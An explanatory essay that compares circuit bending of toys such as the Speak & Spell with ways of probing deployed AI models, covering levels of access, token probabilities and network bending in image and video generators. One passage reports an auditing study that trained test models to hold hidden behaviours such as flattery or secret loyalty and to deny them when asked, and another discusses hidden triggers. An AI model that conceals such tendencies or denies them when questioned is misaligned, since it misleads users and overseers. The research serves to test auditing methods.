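# Circuit bending and the search for unintended behaviour in deployed AI models

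## Background: circuit bending, deployed models and levels of access

Circuit bending is the practice of short-circuiting cheap battery-powered devices, mostly toys and small keyboards, to find sounds that their makers never designed. The bender takes the back off, holds one end of a wire to a point on the circuit board while the toy is playing, touches the other end to one point after another, and listens. When a connection does something interesting, called a bend, the bender marks the two points and usually wires a switch between them later. Reed Ghazala, the American artist who named the craft, describes it in Sound On Sound's *Designing 'Circuit-Bent' Instruments* as a technique of chance that requires no theory of electronics.

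A circuit bender starts with an unmodified device but works on its internals rather than feeding it odd inputs. A toy's intended inputs are its buttons, and in Ghazala's instructions on Oddmusic's *circuit bending* page, the bender presses them or wedges them down only to keep the sound going. The bender does all of the searching on the circuit board, behind a cover that the manufacturer expected to stay on. Typing strange sentences into a chatbot is different because it does not act on the model's internals.

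A deployed model is an AI model that people already use, whether as a product, through a programming interface, or as a file anyone can download. Deployed models also do things their makers did not intend and may not know about. Some methods for finding these behaviours closely resemble circuit bending, such as adding random numbers to a model's internal values. Others are more like pressing buttons in an unusual order. The methods a person can use depend on how much of the model they can access.

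### From text to output

A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers run a network of simple connected units on a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These learned strengths, called weights, determine what the model does.

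OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of a model whose weights anyone can download. The model is no longer near the frontier, but it follows the same basic sequence of steps as other standard language models, which *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes in general form.

A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The larger gpt-oss model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a list of 2,880 numbers. The lists then pass through 36 layers. At each layer, and at each position in the text, the model draws in information from earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the list, so the list works as a running total. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only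 the last position has access to the entire text so far. The prediction comes from that position, where a final table turns the 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores, one per token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The weights are roughly like the wiring of a toy, and the activations are like the voltages in it. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights, which stay the same for every user and every sentence, while its activations depend on the input. The running total after each of its 36 layers consists of 2,880 numbers, so these totals alone amount to about 104,000 activations for every token of text.

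A chat product gives the model more text than the user sees. Developers arrange each conversation in a fixed chat format, in which every message has a role. The usual roles are system, user and assistant, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the answer the user sees is the model's continuation of the text from that marker.

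OpenAI gives a complete example of such an input, in which the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. It starts with a system message that contains the model's identity, the date and a setting for how much to reason. Next is a developer message, which contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and a description of a weather function the model can call. The user's one-line question follows, and it is normally the only part that a user of a chat product writes.

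The hidden instructions at the top are the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company's Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the programming interface. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use unpublished versions. An outsider who finds something strange in the app therefore cannot easily tell whether it comes from the weights or from the instructions. Circuit benders have a similar problem, because manufacturers often changed their boards between production runs, so two toys with the same name may not bend alike.

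### Levels of access

*Zombie Media* (Hertz and Parikka, 2012), a paper on art made from discarded electronics, describes the ordinary consumer device as a black box, meaning that the user knows that a certain input gives a certain output but cannot see the mechanism in between. AI researchers use the same term. Black-box access to a model means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means being able to read or change the weights and activations.

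Researchers also use the term "grey-box access", but they disagree on its meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean limited access to internals, such as token probabilities or some activations, together with the ability to train the model further on one's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having logs, system prompts and records of tool use but not the weights, as is typically the case for a company that has built its product on another company's model. Someone with complete logs may be unable to measure any probabilities, so it is safer to name what a person can do with the model. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

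| Level of access to a model | What a person can do | Nearest level on a toy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type messages and read replies, with hidden instructions and filters in place | Buttons |
| Programming interface | Write the system prompt; send thousands of inputs by script | Battery and sockets |
| Interface with extra functions | Start the model's reply for it, leave out the chat format, read token probabilities, sometimes read activations | Open board |
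| Published weights | Read and change every weight and activation | Chip interior |

Strictly speaking, a chat window gives access to a system rather than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. A refusal might come from the model, the system prompt or a separate filter. The programming interface removes some of these layers without opening up the model, much as a person can run a toy on a weak battery or plug something into its headphone socket without unscrewing anything.

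Several of the extra functions are still black-box in the strict sense, because they expose nothing inside the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes three. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With user persona sampling, the investigator ends the input with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model produces what a user might write next. With text completion, the investigator drops the roles and markers and has the model continue raw text. These functions let the investigator write parts of the input that a chat product normally fills in itself.

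Token probabilities are a different matter, and they can save an enormous amount of work. The probability of a whole string of tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

If a model gives one particular answer, word for word, once in 10,000 runs, an investigator who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. An investigator who can get the probability of any chosen token can calculate the answer's probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for an exact wording, so an answer that the model could phrase in a thousand ways still requires sampling. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could also use token probabilities to work out architectural details, such as the size of the model's internal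 lists.

At the most open end of this level, a developer can let outsiders work with activations through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. This still gives less access than an open circuit board. A bender can touch any of the points left exposed because the factory needed to solder parts there, whereas an interface has only the functions its maker decided to build. Prefilling and token probabilities are more like additional sockets, and something like bending becomes possible only once the interface lets a person change activations and not just read them.

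Published weights give an experimenter more access than most circuit benders ever get. Ghazala complains of chips sealed under a dot of epoxy, which offer the experimenter little to explore, and Hertz and Parikka argue that each black box, once open, turns out to hold more black boxes. A downloaded model has no sealed part, and every number in it can be read and changed. The larger gpt-oss model takes up about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access after release. The numbers are still hard to understand, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) mostly sets aside information from inside the networks because their complexity makes it hard to use.

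### Undocumented inputs

A person can also get unplanned results from a machine without opening its case, by using an undocumented input, which is an input that the system accepts although its maker's documentation does not describe or support it. A similar idea in computer security is hidden functionality. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, defines this in its *Hidden Functionality* entry as functionality that is undocumented, outside the specification, and not reachable through any interface or command sequence obvious to users or administrators. An undocumented input is something a person sends to a product, and it may or may not turn up hidden functionality, which is a property of the product itself.

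The definition is easy to apply to a processor: the manual lists the instructions, and any other instruction the chip executes is undocumented. It is harder to apply to language models, because their documentation supports text in general, and it would be a stretch to call a bizarre sentence undocumented just because nobody had thought of it. The definition applies more clearly to inputs that break the expected form. For example, OpenAI calls proper use of the chat format critical to getting the best out of the gpt-oss models. These models will process raw text without any markers, but OpenAI does not support it for chat. Glitch tokens, which hardly occurred in a model's training, are a borderline case, because they are valid entries in its vocabulary but no maker intends them to cause trouble.

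A bend and an undocumented input can both produce results that nobody designed, but only the bend changes the machine, by adding a connection. People who compare odd prompts to circuit bending tend to overlook this difference.

### Three kinds of unintended behaviour

Unintended behaviour in a model can be an accident of training. Because the model learns from data rather than written rules, it can pick up behaviour that no developer chose, and developers may learn of it only from users. The strange sounds of a bent toy are the closest equivalent, since nobody put them there and nothing conceals them.

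A model can also have a tendency that it does not disclose, and unlike a toy, it can give a misleading account of itself. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them further so that they would rarely admit to the behaviour when questioned. The models trained to flatter still did so in ordinary replies. The researchers planted these behaviours to score methods of finding them, so the models are evidence about the methods and not about how often such tendencies arise by themselves.

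Finally, some behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces how one such trigger works inside Gaperon, a 32-layer model. Black-box access looks weakest for finding triggers, partly because there are so many possibilities to test. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about 40 billion possible two-token triggers. At a thousand inputs per second, trying them all would take around 15 months, and trying all the three-token ones would take more than 250,000 years. A real search could be faster, since a partial match might shift the output a little, but Charnock and colleagues also conclude that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the space of inputs.

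The three kinds overlap. Some of the planted tendencies in *AuditBench* appear only in particular contexts, so they are both undisclosed and dependent on something like a trigger. An accident of training can also go unnoticed until the model receives a very specific input.

Ghazala's bender has no goal in mind and "has no idea where the trail will lead", according to a 2003 passage quoted in A Way with Words' entry on *circuit bending*. That attitude is easy to adopt with a chatbot. But the bender also has a wire and an open circuit board, while most people who probe the strongest commercial models have no access to the internals, because the models run on the providers' computers. What carries over from circuit bending to the search for unintended behaviour in deployed models, and does it still carry over when people can reach only inputs and outputs?

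## How circuit bending works, shown on a talking toy

Reed Ghazala came across circuit bending by accident as a teenager. He left a toy 9-volt amplifier switched on in a desk drawer, with the back of its case missing. When he closed the drawer, the amplifier's circuit shorted against something metal, and it started to make noises that reminded him of the huge synthesizers of the day. In Synthtopia's *Reed Ghazala Interview*, he remembers sounds that rose in pitch over and over, like a modern police siren. He told Sound On Sound that he immediately wondered what he could get by shorting the amplifier on purpose and, since an amplifier makes no sound of its own, what would happen if he shorted a device that does.

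Accounts of the accident vary. Ghazala gives the year as "'66 or '67" on Oddmusic. In a 2005 letter to CDM, a music technology site, he says he was 15, but in a 2019 text that CDM reprinted in 2022, he says it happened in 1967, when he was 14. According to Vice, the amplifier touched the metal desk itself. These differences matter little for the method. In the 2005 letter, Ghazala also dates his first bent instrument to 1967 and the term "circuit-bending" to 1992, about 25 years later, when he began writing about the practice for the magazine EMI.

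A 2011 post on the Miskatonal blog says Ghazala does not claim to have been the first circuit bender, and it mentions Serge Tcherepnin, who later designed synthesizers. In the 1950s, Tcherepnin found points inside a transistor radio that changed the sound when he touched them, and he wired them to metal contacts on the case. In the description of one of his keyboards, Ghazala thanks Louis and Bebe Barron, who composed the electronic score of the film *Forbidden Planet*. CDM suggests that Leon Theremin's accidental radio experiments were arguably the first circuit bend, and BlackFlash (2013) asks whether Theremin was already bending in 1928. That seems like a stretch, because Theremin was building his own instrument, while a bender starts with someone else's finished product.

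### Searching the board

The bender's wire is a test lead with a small screwdriver clipped to each end. In Ghazala's instructions on Oddmusic, the bender holds one tip against a copper trace, the leg of a component or the pin of a chip, and moves the other over the rest of the board. A touch may do nothing, or it may change the sound completely. After trying the whole board and marking the interesting pairs of points, the bender moves the first tip to a new point and repeats the process until the whole circuit has been searched.

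It is easy to work out how long this takes. A plain wire conducts equally well in both directions, so the order of the two points makes no difference, and a board with 60 exposed points has

$$\frac{60 \times 59}{2} = 1{,}770$$

pairs. At two seconds a pair, the search takes 59 minutes. A bender who sweeps the entire board from every fixed point will try each pair twice and need about two hours. Either way, one person can try every single connection on a small toy in an evening, and this is a large part of why the craft can do without theory. (The possible two-token inputs to a language model, by comparison, run to tens of billions.)

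The search is incomplete because it tests only one wire at a time. The 1,770 bends form about 1.57 million pairs, and testing them all would take 36 days of continuous probing. The result can also depend on what the toy is doing at the moment of contact, so a connection that has no effect during one word might have an effect during another.

To make a bend permanent, the bender solders a wire with a toggle switch between the two marked points. Other components can replace the switch or be added next to it on the same wire. A variable resistor lets the player adjust the effect with a dial. A photoresistor responds to the shadow of a hand, and a humidity sensor responds to breath. Ghazala also uses body contacts, pieces of metal on the case that let a small current flow through the player's skin. He discovered these by touching the original amplifier's circuit with his bare fingers.

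Some boards have more good bends than the case has room for switches. Circuitbenders, a British site that sells bending parts and publishes free guides, says that on Yamaha's VSS toy samplers almost any short between two pins of the 16-pin memory chip produces a good effect. It says this would take 106 switches, although 16 pins make 120 pairs. It solves the problem by wiring each pin to a socket on the front panel, so the player can connect the sockets with patch cables and use several bends at once.

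All of this can destroy the toy. Ghazala considers that rare, and says on Oddmusic that he blew up only one component in 30 years, by applying too high a voltage from an external power supply. The composer Nicolas Collins is more cautious, and one of the basic rules in his *Hardware Hacking* (2004) is to avoid random connections made with bare wire or a screwdriver, because they can destroy a circuit. Both say beginners should use only battery-powered devices, for safety, and cheap ones, because some will break. A second-hand toy costs a few dollars, which makes trial and error affordable.

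### Inside the Speak & Spell

The most famous circuit-bent device is the Speak & Spell, a talking spelling toy that Texas Instruments released in 1978. Since that year, Ghazala has been turning it and its sister toys into instruments he calls Incantors. Hertz and Parikka describe the result as noisy, tangled sound that "stutters, loops, screams and beats".

The toy has a controller that reads the keys and selects a word, memory chips that hold the recorded vocabulary in coded form, and a speech chip that turns the code into sound. The speech chip, the TMC0281, was the first speech synthesizer on a single chip, and IEEE Spectrum quotes Gene Frantz, one of the toy's four designers, as saying that this had been thought impossible. The chip uses linear predictive coding, which stores instructions for a simple model of the human vocal tract instead of the sound itself.

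In that model, each new sound sample is a weighted sum of the previous ten, plus a fresh push from a source:

$$s_n = G\,u_n + \sum_{k=1}^{10} a_k\, s_{n-k}$$

Here $s_n$ is the sample, $u_n$ is the source, $G$ sets the loudness, and the ten weights $a_k$ describe the shape of the mouth and throat. For vowels the source is a regular pulse, like the vibration of the vocal cords, and for sounds such as "s" it is noise. The shape changes slowly in real speech, so the chip needs new settings only about 40 times a second. (The chip stores the weights in an equivalent form, as ten "reflection coefficients".)

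The best available source for the details is *TMS5220*, a technical page on the speech module for a Texas Instruments home computer. It covers the pins, timing and data format of the TMS5220, a relative of the toy's chip. The two chips differ in some respects; for example, the toy's chip uses five bits for pitch and the TMS5220 uses six. The workings described below are documented for the TMS5220, but the explanations of what a bend does to them are inferences, except for the clock.

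The clock sets the speed of everything the speech chip does. On the TMS5220, a resistor and a capacitor set an oscillator to 640 kHz, which gives 8,000 sound samples a second. At 800 kHz, the chip produces 10,000. The samples stay the same, so a word takes four-fifths of the time and every frequency in it is 25% higher, or nearly four semitones. A bend that affects the clock resistor therefore changes pitch and speed together. *TMS5220* lists both settings, with the range of resistors for each, and Collins and Circuitbenders both describe the same effect in toys generally, so this explanation is about as well established as any in circuit bending.

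Disturbing the address lines should make the toy speak from the wrong place in its memory. To find a word, the speech chip sends the memory a 20-bit address in five pieces of four bits, over four wires. Fourteen of those bits give the location, four select a memory chip, and two do nothing. Because the pieces share the wires, the wire that carries the lowest bit of the location also carries three higher ones. If a bend holds that wire at zero, the starting point can shift by 1, 16, 256 or 4,096 bytes, or any sum of these, in a memory of 16,384 bytes. Speech then starts in the middle of a word, or in a different word.

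The data format makes this worse. Each group of settings, called a frame, varies in length. On the TMS5220, a full frame for a vowel takes 50 bits, a frame that repeats the previous shape takes 11, and silence takes 4. No marker separates the frames, so the chip can find the start of one only if it has read the previous one correctly. If it starts in the wrong place, or if a bend on the data line flips the wrong bit, it will read part of a throat shape as a volume setting, and the following frames will probably be wrong too. This would explain the scrambled, half-human sounds of a bent Speak & Spell.

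The sounds sometimes continue for a long time, which is harder to explain. The chip stops speaking when the four volume bits at the start of a frame are all ones. If misread data behaved like random bits, this stop code would appear about once in every 16 frames, so a burst of nonsense would last about 0.4 seconds on average. A long unbroken stream needs an additional cause, such as a connection that blocks the stop code or a controller that keeps restarting the speech.

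Loops are also hard to explain. A stutter is much too short to come from the chip missing a stop code and replaying its whole memory, which would take more than a minute at the normal speaking rate. The cause may instead be a bend that joins two of the memory's command wires. A pulse on one wire makes the memory load an address, a pulse on the other makes it send the next bit, and pulses on both together make it jump to an address stored at the current location. Joining the wires could therefore turn ordinary reading into a series of jumps. Each location leads to only one other, so the jumps must eventually return to a location already visited and then repeat. This is a guess, and a short loop could just as well come from the controller. Ghazala can install a loop control on an Incantor without knowing which explanation is right.

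### Same name, different toy

A bend found on one toy may not work on another of the same name. Ghazala told Sound On Sound that production changes can make two such toys so different that "my charts can fry other people's models". He says this makes it very difficult to publish safe diagrams, and the magazine concludes that mass-producing most bent instruments would be close to impossible.

The Speak & Spell was sold with different versions of its speech chip. Plogue, a company that makes software versions of old speech chips, took apart a large collection of Texas Instruments devices and found at least eight variants of the chip. American Speak & Spells with raised buttons have one variant, and later American ones with a flat membrane keyboard have another with a different loudness table. British ones have a third, which is why American cartridges sound odd in them. A different loudness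 table would not make an old bending chart dangerous unless the wiring had also changed, and the evidence on that point comes from Ghazala's experience.

Ghazala told Sound On Sound that the epoxy-covered chips he complains of were only an occasional drawback, and that he thought at the time the growing supply of cheap, complex circuits more than made up for them. He has since found a way to affect sealed chips, which he describes in a 2022 article on CDM. While building an instrument from a Casio SA-2 keyboard, he installed a plasma display and found that switching it on shut the keyboard down. He suspected the two were competing for power, so he gave the display its own supply, but the keyboard still crashed. He concluded that radio energy from the display was disturbing the chips. When he added a dial to vary the display's power, he found a level at which the keyboard played random music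 instead of crashing.

Ghazala calls this "radiation-bending" and argues that the radiation gets through the epoxy. His test with the separate supply rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But he did not measure the radiation's frequency or establish which component it affects, so the chip under the epoxy may not be the part that responds. In another keyboard, he attached three heating coils from a vape pen to heat-sensitive components and fitted dials to control the coils' temperature.

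Lowering the supply voltage is a simpler way to disturb the whole toy. Many people have heard a toy behave strangely as its batteries ran down. To reproduce this effect on demand, Circuitbenders recommends putting a variable resistor of 1,000 ohms or less between the positive battery terminal and the board. Increasing the resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the circuit. According to the site, this works especially well on Casio's SA keyboards and not at all on some other machines.

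*TMS5220* gives part of the reason. It specifies the speech chip only for supply voltages within about 10% of the normal level. Even when the power comes on quickly, the chip's internal circuit resets it properly only 95% of the time, so software has to send extra commands to guarantee a reset. A sagging supply can therefore leave the digital parts of a toy in states their designers never planned for, although the exact states depend on the chip.

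These methods resemble what a person can do to a machine without opening it, although Ghazala and Circuitbenders usually install the controls inside the case. They are not bends in the strict sense because they do not join two chosen points. The experimenter can choose how much heat, radio energy or voltage to apply, but has limited or no control over where it acts, so a result gives little indication of which part of the circuit produced it. There is also far less to search, since a board with 1,770 possible connections has only one battery voltage.

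### Opening the box without understanding it

Hertz and Parikka see a political point in circuit bending. Manufacturers glue cases shut, use batteries that are hard to replace and include no parts that a user can service, so people throw devices away when they stop working, and often before. By their account, people in the United States alone discard about 250 million working computers, televisions, video recorders and phones every year. They borrow the word "punctualization" from actor-network theory, a branch of sociology, for the way people come to treat a complicated assembly of parts as one simple object. A toy, for example, becomes just a thing that makes a sound when a child presses a button. Taking it apart makes the parts, and the industry behind them, visible again.

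Circuit bending matters to Hertz and Parikka's argument because benders are not experts. The inside of the toy is meant for experts, but a person with no training can open it and change what the toy does. Hertz (2012), in *Art After New Media*, likewise treats Ghazala's work as an exploration of the hidden layer of technology. Hertz and Parikka want to extend the approach to history by reusing dead media and old archives in ways their makers did not intend.

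An engineer could reply that the box is not really open. Hertz and Parikka define a black box as a system that people neither understand nor access technically, and bending provides access without understanding. The bender learns that joining two points makes the toy stutter, but not why. Some people who like electronic instruments are wary of this. Circuitbenders, which is sympathetic to the craft, tells readers to find a chip's datasheet before "probing blindly", and warns that shorts on the main processor can wipe a machine's memory. In 2005 a writer on the synthesizer blog Matrixsynth contrasted ordinary modification, which adds functions and keeps the original design, with bending, which he thought was in a sense mutilation. However, he was mainly worried about damage to rare old synthesizers, not about benders' ignorance of the circuits.

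Ghazala sees the lack of theory as an advantage. In a 2004 article, which Bibliolore summarizes, he argues that a bender doesn't need the science of electronics, just as a modern painter doesn't need the science of making pigments. This is hard to dispute for his purposes, since someone who wants a strange sound has succeeded once they get it, and a theory of the circuit would not make the sound any better.

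He relies on theory more than his slogans suggest. On Oddmusic he highly recommends that beginners read an introductory electronics book and build a kit before their first project, and calls it "much better" to start with a general understanding. He also designs some instruments from scratch in the conventional way, including the Photon Clarinet, which the player controls by moving hands over light sensors. Once the prototype worked, he shorted it "blindly" everywhere, as he told Sound On Sound, and built some of what he found into the final design. He knew what the circuit was supposed to do, but random probing still turned up behaviour he had not planned.

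Not having an explanation becomes a problem when the bender moves on to another toy. A marked pair of points is a reliable result on the unit where the bender found it, since anyone can flip the switch and hear the difference. But the bender can't use it to predict what the same connection will do after a production change, which is why Ghazala's charts can be dangerous. An explanation can carry over to a different unit, and even to a toy the bender has never seen.

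Collins teaches something in between. He promises "an absolute minimum of theory" and tells readers to design by ear. His first exercise with a toy looks a lot like bending, except that readers probe with a wet fingertip instead of a wire. But he also tells them where to look. Most toys since the early 1980s are simple computers, and a clock circuit sets their speed, so he tells readers to try the resistors close to a chip and next to a small capacitor. If the pitch goes up, they have probably found the clock.

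Only then does Collins explain what happened. Skin conducts a little, so a finger across a resistor gives the current a second path, and the combined resistance is lower than either of the two:

$$R = \frac{R_1 R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Suppose the clock resistor is 200,000 ohms and the fingertip is 800,000. In parallel they make 160,000 ohms. The frequency of this kind of clock is roughly proportional to one over the resistance, so it rises by 25%, the same increase as from 8,000 to 10,000 samples a second.

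Collins has the reader test this explanation. The reader removes the clock resistor, reads its value from the coloured stripes, and tries one resistor with at least twice the resistance and another with about half. The pitch should fall with the higher resistance and rise with the lower. If nothing changes when the reader replaces the original with a variable resistor, the original was probably not part of the clock, and the reader has to search again.

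This theory also shows what a blind search with a wire will miss. A bare wire has almost no resistance, so connecting it across the clock resistor would probably stop the clock instead of changing its speed, and the bender might mark the spot as a crash or ignore it. A finger across the resistor can only make the clock faster. To slow the clock down, which Collins considers the more interesting effect, the bender has to remove the resistor or disconnect one end of it to add more resistance. None of the 1,770 pairs includes that change, because it requires breaking a connection and the search only adds them.

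Collins also has his readers listen to a circuit before they change anything. A telephone pickup, which is a coil of wire plugged into a small amplifier, makes the magnetic fields around a working circuit audible, and the sound changes as the coil moves from one chip to another. In his 2022 CDM article, Ghazala uses probes and an amplifier to find signals inside a toy that never reach its speaker. Both methods mostly read the circuit without altering it, which resembles reading a model's activations, whereas a bend is more like changing them.

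Collins explains little beyond the clock. Why a Speak & Spell scrambles its words depends on the speech format and the memory wiring, which his explanation doesn't cover. Plogue had to do much more work to understand the chips at that level. Its developer wrote a set of coded speech streams, each testing one unusual case, played them through every chip variant and compared the recordings. This comparison used only inputs and outputs, though he fed the speech chips directly instead of pressing the toy's keys. He then read out the chips' internal tables through a pin that Texas Instruments had included for testing. He used the results to write software that closely imitates the chips, and the same code runs the program's circuit-bending section.

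## Artists who bend generative models

Some artists treat a trained neural network much as Ghazala treats a toy. They open it, change something between the input and the output, and see or hear what comes out. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, named the practice and demonstrated it on models that generate images and sound. The paper's original conference version does not mention circuit bending, but others have since made the connection. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025), in *Explainability-in-Action*, write that circuit bending inspired the method, and Metacreation Lab's *Model Bending (ComfyUI)* page traces the word "bending" to it. Kotowski (2025), in *Network Bending*, offered people without deep technical expertise a workshop that applied Ghazala's philosophy to neural networks for sound. Grierson has since made the connection too, and Cole and Grierson (2026), in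 *AttentionBender*, list Ghazala as a predecessor beside the film-maker Stan Brakhage and the video artist Nam June Paik.

### A function between two layers

Broad, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, write the method out for a network with two layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$, adds some fixed numbers $b$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$. The normal output is

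$$p' = \sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2)$$

Network bending inserts a function $f$ between the layers:

$$u = \sigma(W_2\, f(\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)) + b_2)$$

The function $f$ can be as simple as multiplying by five. It usually has a setting, such as a multiplier or an angle, that works like the dial on a bent toy. The weights do not change, so removing $f$ restores the original model.

For example, suppose a tiny network has one input number, two activations in the middle and one output, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $W_1 = (2, 1)$, $b_1 = (-1, -1)$, $W_2 = (-1, 2)$ and $b_2 = 0$. For an input of 2, the first layer gives 3 and 1. The second computes $-3 + 2 = -1$, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.

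| Input | Bend | Activations passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Second activation set to zero | 3 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second activation multiplied by 5 | 3 and 5 | 7 |
| 1 | Second activation multiplied by 5 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the second activation by five changes the output for some inputs, but removing it has no visible effect, so someone who tried only removal would wrongly conclude that it does nothing. With an input of 1, the activation is already zero, so multiplying it has no effect either. Similarly, a wire added to a toy can do nothing during one word and scramble the next.

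Network bending only loosely resembles circuit bending. Ghazala joins two points that had no connection, whereas network bending is more like cutting a trace and soldering an effects pedal into the gap. A technique by the artist and researcher Vít Růžička, described in a survey by Broad, Berns and colleagues, is closer to a circuit bend. It randomly swaps features within a layer of an image generator, so that later layers receive signals from the wrong places. The survey also covers *Neural Glitch* (2018), for which Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or exchanged the weights of image generators, which is more like replacing a toy's resistors at random. In *Network Bending as Circuit-Bending Inspired Live Neural Synthesis Hacking*, Kotowski and Font (2026) also change a network's weights, doing so while it produces sound, and they call this network bending too.

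### What the bends revealed in image generators

Broad, Leymarie and Grierson worked mainly with StyleGAN2, at the time the leading generator of realistic images without text prompts. They used separate versions trained on faces, churches and cats. Each layer of StyleGAN2 computes a set of features, and each feature is a grid of activations that can be treated as a small greyscale picture. The function they insert into the network can therefore be an ordinary image filter that rotates the grid, shrinks it, thickens its bright areas or sets it to zero.

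The face model has 5,056 features across 16 layers. In his doctoral thesis, *Expanding the Generative Space*, Broad (2024) reports finding in early experiments that changing a single feature seldom has a meaningful effect, because the network is so redundant. He and his co-authors therefore grouped the features. For each layer, they trained a small extra network on the activation grids from 1,000 generated images, then used a standard clustering algorithm to put features with similar spatial patterns together. This produced 68 groups without anyone labelling images.

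Many of the groups controlled something recognizable. Setting one group to zero removed the eyes, and the model filled the gap with skin. Thickening the bright areas in another enlarged the nose. Multiplying a group in the first layer by −1 removed the facial features, while reducing one near the end to a tenth of its strength drained the colour. For the video *Disembodied Gaze*, Broad zeroed every group in the layer except the one for eyes. The eyes still came out perfectly, surrounded by textures resembling hair and skin. Together, the two bends are good evidence that the model needs this group to draw eyes and doesn't need any other group in the same layer to do so.

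In the church model, zeroing one group of features removed only a small piece of roof behind some trees, so the group looked unimportant. When the researchers multiplied the same group by five, the trees disappeared and the church behind them gained gabled roofs on both sides. Broad and colleagues conclude that removal alone cannot establish what a feature does, and they attribute the result to redundancy in the network. The toy network above produces the same pattern because a threshold hides small changes, and the church pictures do not settle which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the conclusion about removal applies to anyone who tests a model by deleting parts of it.

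The names of the groups are less certain. The researchers judged from the altered pictures that a group was "responsible for" eyes or textures. They did not measure how often a bend had the same effect across many faces, and an eye group could also affect something nobody checked. The evidence for sound is even weaker. The researchers trained a model on 3,461 music tracks and found groups that seemed to control sharp attacks or low frequencies, but they judged this mostly from pictures of the sound. Broad admits in the thesis that a bug made the audio very noisy.

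### AttentionBender

Unlike the older StyleGAN2, most current video generators work by removing random noise in a series of steps, guided by a text prompt. Cole and Grierson built AttentionBender for Wan 2.1, an open video model, using the small version, which has 1.3 billion weights and 30 layers. They bend cross-attention, the part of each layer where the prompt influences the picture.

Cross-attention works by dividing the video into patches and calculating, for each patch, how much to draw on each word of the prompt:

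$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the patches, while $K$ and $V$ come from the words. Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ gives a score for each patch-word pair, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a convenient range, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add to one. These weights determine how much of each word's content, $V$, the patch receives. The weights for one word, laid out over the frame, form its attention map. In a video of a white horse in a field, the map for "horse" is bright where the horse will appear.

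AttentionBender intercepts a video model's attention maps, arranges them as frames, and rotates, scales, shifts, flips, blurs, sharpens or amplifies them. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and lets the model continue. Cole and Grierson used five prompts with three random starting points each, and varied the operation, its strength, and the words, steps and layers it affected. This produced 4,560 videos, about 300 for each combination of prompt and starting point. They used a large grid to compare these by eye with unbent videos.

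Shifting the maps to the right moved the scene's main content to the right across prompts and starting points, but the subject often smeared, broke up or dissolved on the way. Enlarging the maps by 4% made a ship slightly larger, while bigger changes mostly deformed it. Rotating the maps distorted the scene more as the angle grew, without rotating it, though a roughly symmetrical flower survived better than other subjects. Blurring the maps removed fine detail such as fur and leaves but left the outlines largely intact. Sharpening them added detail, including in parts of the background unrelated to the main subject.

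The vertical flip is the most informative failure. The cross-attention maps were upside down, but the sky stayed above the ground and the horse's head above its feet, although its nose turned into something like a hoof. Cole and Grierson infer that cross-attention roughly distributes content over the frame, while other parts of the model control what things look like and which way up they go.

The equation supports the first half of this. Suppose a patch at the top of the frame has a weight of 0.8 for "horse" and 0.2 for "field", and a patch at the bottom has 0.1 and 0.9. Flipping the maps swaps these weights, so the bottom patch now receives mostly "horse". But the content of "horse" is the same list of numbers whichever patch receives it, and the flipped map contains no instruction to draw the animal upside down. The flip also leaves alone each patch's running total and its connections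 to neighbouring patches. The experiment bent only cross-attention, so it cannot show which of those other parts keeps the horse upright.

Bending the map of a single word, even the main noun, often left the video almost the same. Cole and Grierson suggest that the text encoder has already spread the noun's meaning across other words before cross-attention begins. This is plausible, and they could test it by bending the maps of one word, then two, then three, to see when the horse changes noticeably. Bending during the first three of the ten denoising steps had more effect than bending during the last three. Bending six layers had less effect than bending all 30, as expected from a fifth of the intervention. Comparing equal groups of six layers is fairer, and there the middle layers had the most effect.

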